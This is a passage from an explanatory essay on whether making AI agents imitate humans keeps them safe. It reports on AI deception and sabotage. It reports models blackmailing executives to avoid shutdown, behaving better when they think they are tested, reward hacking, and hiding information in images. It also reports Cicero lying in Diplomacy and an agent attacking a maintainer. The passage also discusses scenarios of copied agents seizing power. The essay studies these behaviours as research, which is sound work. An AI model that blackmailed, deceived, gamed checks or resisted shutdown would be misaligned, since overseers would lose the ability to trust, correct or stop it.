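The organizers have since revised the benchmark, and scores from different versions aren't directly comparable. Gigaflow's model scored 0.62 without any human data. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that the traffic simulator SUMO, whose cars follow hand-written formulas, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version. Evidently, a model can reproduce many of the statistics of human driving without learning from human drivers.

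A perfectly realistic driver would also make human mistakes. Several teams in the 2023 contest designed their agents to avoid collisions. Montali and colleagues acknowledge that people would prefer this, but note that real traffic includes distracted drivers and that removing every collision makes a simulation less realistic. They are right about simulated traffic, because a self-driving car needs practice with bad drivers, but it would be absurd to penalize the car itself for avoiding collisions.

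The score can also hide rare but serious failures because it is an average over scenes. It can't exceed 1, so a model that does something bizarre in one scene out of 1,000 loses at most 0.001 points. With few crashes or near misses, the recordings offer little evidence of how people behave when a crash is imminent. None of the nine original measures covers obeying traffic lights or stop signs. A model could roll through every stop sign and still score well if its speed and position resembled those of the recorded drivers.

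### Can people tell who is driving?

Stanton and colleagues tested whether people could recognize automated driving from the car behind. They filmed a Tesla Model S changing lanes on British highways, with the first version of Tesla's Autopilot in control half the time and a human driver the other half. In an online survey, 769 people classified 60 five-second clips.

People said "Autopilot" for 50.2% of the automated lane changes and 49.5% of the human ones. The study included more than 34,000 judgments, which leaves little doubt that they couldn't tell these clips apart.

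But the clips showed only successful lane changes. A person had started each automated one by moving the turn signal, so the software never had to decide whether to change lanes. Like the navigation tests in video games, the study tested style of movement, so an early version of Autopilot could look human for five seconds even though it still needed a human to supervise it.

A judge who has to drive alongside a car may notice more than one who only watches it. In *Interactive Driving Turing Test with Think-Aloud Protocol*, Tang, Zillmann and colleagues had 30 people share a simulated highway with a car controlled by either a human or a computer model of a human driver, and describe their thoughts aloud. Participants rated the other car separately for realism, predictability, safety and aggressiveness, which is sensible because an aggressive driver can also be realistic.

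Stanton and colleagues see their result as a problem, and conclude that a car should show everyone around it when it is in automated mode. When the automation reaches its limits, it may hand control back to a driver who hasn't been steering, and who can take up to 40 seconds to regain stable control. During that time the car might brake hard or swerve, and a driver behind it who assumes an attentive person has been driving will not be prepared.

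If an automated car that passes for human-driven stops driving like a human in an emergency, it can be harder to predict than an obviously automated one. But labeling the cars has its own risk. Stanton and colleagues cite the concern that people will play chicken with cars they know to be cautious. Drivers can't single out automated cars this way if they can't identify them.

### The careful driver and the reasonable person

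Lawmakers have mostly avoided using the typical driver as the standard. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for self-driving cars to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, also refers to a competent and careful human driver in setting out how well a system must avoid collisions.

Careful drivers can be a much higher standard than the average driver. Suppose careful drivers account for 90% of all miles and reckless drivers for the other 10%, and the reckless drivers crash ten times as often per mile. The average crash rate is then 1.9 times that of the careful drivers. A self-driving car that crashed 40% less than average would still crash about 14% more than a careful driver.

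Rane proposes holding AI systems, including self-driving cars, to the law's reasonable person standard. In American law, people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution that a reasonable person would have taken in the same circumstances to prevent foreseeable harm. The standard doesn't depend on what a particular person usually does or is capable of. Rane cites the English case Vaughan v. Menlove (1837), in which a man built a haystack beside his neighbor's land despite repeated warnings that it was a fire hazard. After it burned down the neighbor's property, he argued that he hadn't been intelligent enough to foresee the danger. The court made him pay anyway. Rane concludes that a reputation for erratic behavior shouldn't excuse an AI system or the people responsible for it.

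The reasonable person is also more flexible than a written rule. A speed limit of 25 miles per hour applies in any weather, while a ban on driving too fast for the conditions requires judgment. Rane proposes that researchers look at the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as how many, and ask whether a person could have understood a mistake and limited the damage. This preserves much of what is useful about human-likeness, because other drivers have a better chance of avoiding an automated car that errs in a familiar way.

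The reasonable person is a standard of acceptability. Texting while driving falls short of it, even though a human driver might plausibly text and one who never does is unrepresentative of the population. An imitator can't learn the standard only by watching traffic, because recordings show what drivers did but not which of them drove reasonably. Somebody has to select good examples or judge the agent's conduct, and an agent that learns to please a judge may learn to fool the judge instead.

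The standard is also hard to turn into a number. Rane describes a criminal case in which a trial judge told the jury that "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of zero to ten. The Nevada Supreme Court overturned the instruction, holding that the concept is inherently qualitative. Driving researchers have already had to choose numbers, and their choices differ. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note that one popular benchmark penalizes running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while another ignores red lights and strongly rewards making progress.

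Rane acknowledges that ideas of what is reasonable vary by place and over time, and that they have sometimes been unjust. Rane also sees no need for the standard where inhuman solutions are valuable and the system stays within a contained setting, such as a Go board. Rane gives a self-driving car as one example of a system that does need it.

### What crash rates show and miss

According to Waymo's published safety data, its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile in real traffic than comparable human drivers. Waymo has an interest in this result, and it is easier to be safer than drivers in general than to be safer than careful ones. In the example with reckless drivers, a car would have to crash about 47% less often than average to match the careful drivers.

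Waymo's cars are therefore very unlike people in how often they are involved in injury crashes, and nobody would want them to be more similar. An agent that had to match human drivers exactly would have to injure people as often as those drivers do. A KL limit with the agent's policy as the first argument would not require this. If people had an injury crash on one trip in 100,000, an agent that never had one would have to diverge from them by only about 0.00001 nats per trip. The limit therefore allows a car to be much safer than people, but it also allows one that copies human drivers, crashes included.

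Crash rates don't capture everything, though. A driverless car could enter a stretch of freeway closed for construction, then try to get around patrol cars holding back traffic, without hitting anything.

An injury count would not reveal that the car tried to pass the patrol cars blocking the road. A person watching would probably see at once that something was wrong, since most drivers know to stay behind police in that situation. Comparing the car's behavior with ordinary human driving would therefore give a better warning than the crash rate, though an imperfect one, because people sometimes drive into closed lanes out of confusion or impatience. Road closures are also unusual, so a system that imitates human drivers has few examples to learn from.

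Under the reasonable person standard, it doesn't matter how many other drivers have made the same mistake, and novelty is only a limited excuse. Rane recounts a case where a company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lighted heater. A rat ran out of a machine with gasoline on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back inside, and the machine exploded. The court held the company liable because an explosion was foreseeable, even though a burning rat was not. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its cars may behave erratically around road closures has to take precautions, even if it could not have predicted what they would do at a particular closure.

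## Whether human-likeness excludes deception, sabotage and seizing power

Comparing an agent with ordinary people can expose a car that tries to get around a police roadblock, but it is less useful against the behavior people fear most from capable AI. People lie, sabotage one another's work and seize power, so an agent could do all of these and still be acting like a human. Supporters of human-likeness limits reply that people rarely manage such things on a catastrophic scale, and an agent that really behaved like a person wouldn't either.

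### The case for copying people

In *Just Imitate Humans?*, a 2019 forum post, Michael Cohen, who later led the research on the silent teacher, argued that an AI that imitates people could be safe and powerful. He proposed recording a household of people who took turns at a computer, training an imitator to predict what they would type, and running many fast copies of it. He hoped the copies could do enough work, including surveillance, to stop anyone from building a more dangerous AI.

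Cohen gave several reasons to expect the copies to be safe. People pursue their goals lazily and with common sense, so accurate copies would too. An inaccurate copy might have slightly wrong values, but complete indifference to human life would be an extreme error. The people in charge could also control what the copies saw, and could reward or punish them using almost no resources. That makes the job more like governing a large population, which people have done before, than like restraining a superintelligence.

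One commenter objected that people are fairly harmless only while they have little power over others, and expected the copies to become a clique hostile to real people. Cohen thought operators could prevent this because they would have total surveillance and full control of information, and called the arrangement "a dictator's dream". Another commenter worried that running such a system might corrupt its operators.

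The proposal suggests that taking over the world may not require any inhuman behavior. Cohen was fairly sure that seven billion human-level copies could do it, and thought that further discussion might convince him that 1,000 would be enough. He wanted them to do it for a good cause, but the same number of copies could also do it for a bad one.

Other commenters doubted that training would produce anything like a person. They argued that planning is a fairly simple skill and human values are complicated, so an imitator might learn to plan before it learned what people want. Cohen answered that the recordings would immediately rule out a brilliant planner with other goals, because it would have tried to take over the world and the people in the recordings didn't. But a planner biding its time would type exactly what the people typed, so the recordings couldn't rule it out. The theorem Cohen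 and colleagues proved in 2024 depends on the same gap in the evidence.

Cohen's better reply was that a program imitating people while secretly pursuing its own goals has to contain both a model of people and those goals, so it is larger than a program that only imitates. Developers could therefore exclude it by favoring small, fast programs. This works if training reliably finds the simplest imitator. A commenter thought it might not, because an imitator with alien goals can improve its predictions by learning more about people, without its goals becoming any more human.

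### A villain with only human means

According to a 2016 argument, imitating a person limits an AI's abilities even if that person is a villain. An AI that imitated Hitler would have only Hitler's abilities, so it couldn't hack a human brain or design a self-replicating machine. Asking it a question would be like writing Hitler a letter and reading his answer. Similarly, a chess master who plays indistinguishably from an ordinary player won't win many games.

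This is a good argument against superhuman means, but critics replied that human means can be enough. Hitler took power in Germany within 13 years, and a dictator can start a war without leaving the room. In poker and espionage, unlike chess, you can win by looking weaker than you are.

The comparison with a letter also assumes that the AI can only answer questions. Many current agents can send email and write and run software. Using one to imitate a malicious person would be more like hiring that person than exchanging letters with them.

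### An AI that no test could expose

*Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, another forum post, presents the argument from likeness as a proof:

1. Assume that every person could have a machine copy that no detector could tell from the original. The detector may use up to 10^30 calculations and observe a year of behavior, including times when the person is sleepy, distracted or slightly drunk.
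2. Imagine replacing the people who run the world with their copies, one at a time, starting at the top.
3. If a replacement detectably changed what happened in the world, that change would reveal the copy. This would contradict the assumption.
4. Copies could therefore replace everyone in power, and every outcome would be as likely as it was under the originals.

The post defines an aligned AI as one that produces the same outcomes as the current system of human government. This is a low standard, and a commenter noted that human governments have produced dictatorship, corruption and genocide, among other things. The post's author replied that many pessimists about AI would count meeting even this standard as a great success. A stronger version of the proof starts with the best possible team of up to ten billion people.

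Differences too small to detect are a problem for the proof. Suppose each replacement raised the chance of a catastrophe by one in 100 billion. No test would detect this, but eight billion replacements would raise the chance by about eight percentage points.

Several commenters raised the more practical objection that an AI could act human only while somebody was testing it. One compared this to hiring a bank teller who passes a test of trustworthiness, then steals everything within reach and flees. Hearing that the teller had failed the test after all would be no comfort. Yet the post's author gives much the same answer about AI, arguing that the assumption covers behavior in all circumstances, so a copy that later acts differently never satisfied it. The author regards the assumption as a mathematical criterion, like a building's center of mass, and not something anybody carries out.

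That keeps the proof valid but removes its practical value, because a developer can test an agent only before relying on it and in a limited number of situations.

An agent can behave differently during a test without understanding it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) describes simulated organisms that learned to play dead during a safety test designed to eliminate the ones that multiplied fastest. Similarly, if a human-likeness test is used to decide which agents survive training, agents that act human only during the test could survive along with those that always act human.

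### Exploits that no player would choose

A human-likeness limit works best against strategies that look absurd to people. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that also gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing. It circled there indefinitely, catching fire and crashing into other boats, and scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

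In StarCraft II, agents rewarded for damaging enemies learned to let the enemies' shields regenerate so they could damage them again. An agent playing Pokémon Red, rewarded for seeing new images, stayed in the first town watching the animated flowers and water. An imitator trained on people who were trying to win would give both strategies very low probabilities, and anyone watching would notice that something was wrong.

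Some exploits are less obviously inhuman. In the dungeon game NetHack, many agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of pursuing the game's real goal, and plenty of people play games this way too.

Others look normal because they fool the judge. One simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp objects, and people judged its success from video. It learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only seemed to be holding it. Comparing its movements with recordings of people grasping objects would probably have exposed the trick, but the judges saw only one camera angle.

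One model was trained to convert aerial photographs into maps and back again. A discriminator checked that the maps looked real, and training also rewarded the model for reconstructing the original photographs. Maps leave out most of the detail in a photograph, so the model hid the missing detail in the map as a faint pattern that people couldn't see. In one reconstruction, black dots reappeared on a white roof that the map showed as plain gray. Nobody had asked the model to hide anything, and its maps still fooled the discriminator, at least initially. A LessWrong commenter had raised a similar danger in 2016, that an AI could hide messages in ordinary-looking images.

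### Cicero

Lying is common enough among people that an agent can learn it by imitation. Diplomacy is a good game for studying this, because players can gain a great deal by promising help and then attacking. Even agents that can't talk deceive other players. Markus Zijlstra, the expert quoted earlier, was once playing Austria when Diplodocus, playing Italy, moved into his territory. It then made several moves that served only to signal friendship. When Zijlstra began cooperating and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately launched a crippling attack.

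Meta's Cicero, which negotiated in typed messages, learned from human games, but its developers also tried to make it honest. According to Park and colleagues, the developers trained it on a "truthful" subset of the human data and trained it to write messages that reflected the moves it expected to make. The developers said it would never intentionally backstab an ally.

Park and colleagues searched the game records and found several cases in which Cicero did. Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England protection against any such invasion. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany it was ready to attack. A later change of plan can't explain the broken promise, because Cicero made the plan with Germany before it made the promise to England. In another game, Cicero broke a nonaggression agreement with Russia and said it had expected Russia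 to betray it.

When a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. The human-likeness limit may have caused this lie rather than failed to prevent it. A person wouldn't explain an absence from a game by saying their servers went down, so an agent that has to sound like a person can't always tell the truth about being a machine.

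Zijlstra describes a subtler habit in Dharna and colleagues' collection. Cicero's honesty training had discouraged false statements about its plans, and a filter removed messages that would hurt its position, including honest ones about a planned betrayal. So it stopped writing to the player it was about to betray. Afterward it often apologized and falsely claimed not to have seen the player's message in time, presumably because people in the training data said this after a silence. Players often forgave it.

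These examples show that Cicero could deceive people, but not how often it did. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured this in 24 games between Cicero and experienced players, who knew they might be facing a program. The human players recorded their planned moves before negotiating and marked which messages they thought were lies. Software extracted the moves each player promised and compared them with the moves they actually made.

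| Messages and suggestions to people | From Cicero | From other people |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that broke a commitment | 0.76% | 1.5% |
| Messages the recipient took for a lie | 14.4% | 7.1% |
| Attempts at persuasion that succeeded | 10.9% | 21.1% |

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, mainly through better tactics. By this measure it broke its word half as often as people did, yet people suspected it of lying twice as often as they suspected one another. They were poor at detecting lies in general, and correctly identified only five of one another's.

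Only about half of the broken commitments the software flagged were real, and it missed nearly a third of those that occurred. It checked for promises about particular moves, so it could miss a broken alliance, the sort of betrayal Park and colleagues describe. But the two studies are compatible. Cicero sometimes deceived people, probably less often than they deceived one another, and it wasn't very good at persuading them.

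An agent that matched these players exactly would have broken about twice as many commitments as Cicero did. If Cicero was more honest than people, the honesty training is probably the reason. Tying it more closely to human play could have made it less honest.

### Promises by language models

Language models also break promises in Diplomacy without any special training for the game. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) tracked four models through eight games each. Each model always played France, and another model, GPT-4o, identified its promises and checked them against its next orders. The table shows the share of each kind of promise that the models broke.

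| Model | Support another player's units | Join an attack | Refrain from attacking | Stay neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 74% | 62% | 34% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 60% | 19% | 10% |
| Kimi K2 | 72% | 62% | 49% | 30% |
| Mistral Small | 76% | 78% | 29% | 23% |

Overall, the models broke between 35% and 51% of their promises. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept promises that were easy to keep and broke those that would have limited their freedom.

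Incompetence may explain much of this. Keeping a promise to stay neutral requires only leaving somebody alone, while keeping a promise to support an ally requires a correctly written order, and the models had particular trouble with support orders. Duffy and colleagues counted a failure to act as a broken promise. The judging was also imprecise. Three versions of the judge, checked on 50 messages, agreed 84% of the time.

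These rates can't be compared with Cicero's because Wongkamjan and colleagues divided broken commitments by all messages, most of which contained no promise. Duffy and colleagues also didn't have people play the same games. Still, their results show that an agent can make fluent, human-sounding promises that are a poor guide to what it will do next. A judge would have to check the orders as well as the negotiations to notice this.

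### Blackmail to avoid being replaced

Outside games, the best-known evidence comes from experiments in which models could blackmail somebody. Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, quotes Anthropic's description of an early version of these experiments. Claude Opus 4 could read emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair.

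Anthropic then tested 16 models from several developers. In one scenario, a company executive planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. that day. VentureBeat quotes Claude's message to him, which ended: "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." Fortune (2025) gives the blackmail rates for five of the models:

| Model | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
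| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that models from every developer resorted to such behavior in at least some cases when it was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. In other scenarios they leaked sensitive information to competitors. They often did these things even when directly ordered not to. Because the researchers had removed the better options, the rates don't predict how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

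People commit blackmail, and a person facing death might well consider it. The experiments don't show how many people would do it in the model's place, but suppose it is one in 100. If the score rewarded survival, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could then blackmail the executive every time. An agent under a KL limit could do the same at a divergence of 4.6 nats, less than half the smaller allowance in the silent teacher experiment. An agent that matched people exactly would do it 1% of the time, which is much better than 96% but still far too often for a system that handles the email of thousands of companies.

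In a separate experiment, the researchers told Claude to decide whether it was in a test or a real situation before acting. It misbehaved more when it stated that the situation was real. The researchers didn't assign these judgments at random, so something else about those runs might explain both the judgment and the misbehavior. But the result is what you would expect if Claude behaves better when it thinks somebody is checking. In that case, a human-likeness test that Claude recognized as a test would give too favorable a result.

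Anthropic said in 2025 that it had seen no evidence of such behavior in real deployments. Anthropic (2026) reported new simulations with models from six developers and described a real case as a warning sign. An autonomous agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a software library for drawing charts, and a maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer to pressure him into reversing the decision, which angry people have also done.

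### Ordinary acts in an inhuman pattern

Sabotage can consist entirely of the kinds of mistakes that people make. Suppose human reviewers miss 10% of the security flaws in a program, more or less at random. An agent could match that error rate while deliberately leaving 10% of the flaws unreported, including the three an attacker needed.

People would miss those three flaws about once in 1,000 reviews. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that chose among complete reviews would miss them at most 10% of the time. An agent under a KL limit could miss them every time if the limit allowed a divergence of about 6.9 nats. To catch the sabotage, a judge would have to know which flaws mattered and notice the pattern.

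Copying creates inhuman patterns too. If one person in 100 would steal from an employer given a certain opportunity, then among 1,000 unrelated clerks about ten would steal, and the other 990 might catch them. If all 1,000 clerks were instead copies of one randomly chosen person, there would be a 1% chance that all of them would steal and nobody would report it.

Each copy on its own is exactly as likely to steal as a randomly chosen person, so a limit on individual agents would detect no difference. A limit on the whole group would detect one, because the copies' joint behavior diverges by about 56 nats from that of 1,000 independent people. The proof about replacing the world's leaders avoids this problem only because it replaces each leader with a copy of that leader.

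Speed matters for a similar reason. An agent that works 100 times as fast as a person can do a year's work in under four days. People who plot to seize power usually need time to recruit allies, any of whom may talk. A group of fast copies could make the same plans before anyone became suspicious, and it wouldn't need to recruit outsiders. A limit on what an agent does but not on how quickly it acts would not rule this out.

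### Assistants as human-like characters

Current AI assistants first learn to imitate human writing, which may affect how they misbehave. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems in stories, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, users are talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

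The theory explains why a model began expressing a desire to harm people or take over the world after researchers trained it to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests. Marks and colleagues think that training on an answer makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give it, and somebody who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious. The same training didn't have this effect when the requests asked for insecure code, since the character was only following instructions.

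If the theory is right, dangerous behavior should come from familiar traits like ambition, paranoia or resentment rather than alien drives. Developers could then look inside a model for the patterns of activity that appear when it processes stories about deceitful people. Human-likeness would make misconduct easier to recognize, but it wouldn't rule it out. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to maximize a business's profits in one simulation, it fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations, as human managers have done.

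Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behavior the theory covers. The model might have goals of its own and merely play the Assistant, or it might be a neutral simulator with no goals beyond those of its characters. One experiment gives a hint that the Assistant's preferences can spread beyond its own replies. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to choose between a task the model liked and one it disliked. Claude completed the message with the result that gave it the task it liked 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. The version without the later training showed no such bias. They don't think this settles the question, and they expect that much heavier training on rewards could make models less like human characters.

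They also want assistants to have some traits that people rarely have, such as being comfortable with being switched off or altered. A human-like character in the blackmail experiment has an obvious motive to resist. Marks and colleagues propose adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data, and they cite a 2026 experiment in which more descriptions of well-behaved AI led to better behavior. The model then imitates an invented ideal that is in some respects less human.

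### Choosing better people to copy

Cohen's answer to many of these problems was to choose carefully which people to imitate. He wrote that he didn't expect everyone to end up dead if the imitator learned from well-adjusted people, however strange things became for the copies. Most people never blackmail anyone, and it would be foolish to copy those who do.

Choosing the people well should help a great deal. If they would blackmail someone once in 10,000 chances instead of once in 100, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could do so at most 1% of the time instead of every time. The benefit is smaller under a KL limit. Blackmailing every time would require 9.2 nats instead of 4.6, which is still within a limit of 10 nats.

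It would be hard to know that the people were that good. To establish with 95% confidence that they would blackmail somebody less than once in 10,000 chances, you would have to give them about 30,000 chances and see no blackmail. Each chance would have to be as tempting as a real one, and the people couldn't know it was a test. Realistically, screening would rely on references, interviews and past conduct, which would mostly cover situations where the person had little to gain by behaving badly.

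*Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually*, a forum post, points out that people already have many of the traits that make advanced AI worrying, including deceptiveness and a tendency to seek power as a means to other ends. Its author thinks that innate social instincts keep most people decent, and that these instincts are weak or missing in 5% to 10% of people and in every AI system so far. If so, an AI could learn to imitate decent people without acquiring the instincts that keep them decent.

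In the comments on the post, the author added that even people with normal instincts have taken part in slavery and genocide. Some believed lies that made taking part easier, and others feared what would happen to their families if they refused. A commenter thought AI might be safer in this respect because a language model has no peer group to put pressure on it. But Cohen imagined some of his copies managing others, so they would have a peer group.

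Developers of language models also can't start with only the people they want a model to imitate. Their models learn from an enormous range of writing, including that of liars and criminals, and later training can bring those characters back, as it did in the insecure-code experiment. Cicero's developers selected for honesty, which seems to have helped, but the agent still falsely claimed to have a girlfriend.

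The people chosen as examples for the agent, like everyone else, have never lived as one of 1,000 copies or been told they would be erased at five o'clock. Recordings of even the kindest people can't show what they would do in those situations, and ordinary human behavior suggests that many of them would fight to survive. A developer who wants the agent to accept being switched off has to teach it that directly, even if most people would not accept it themselves.
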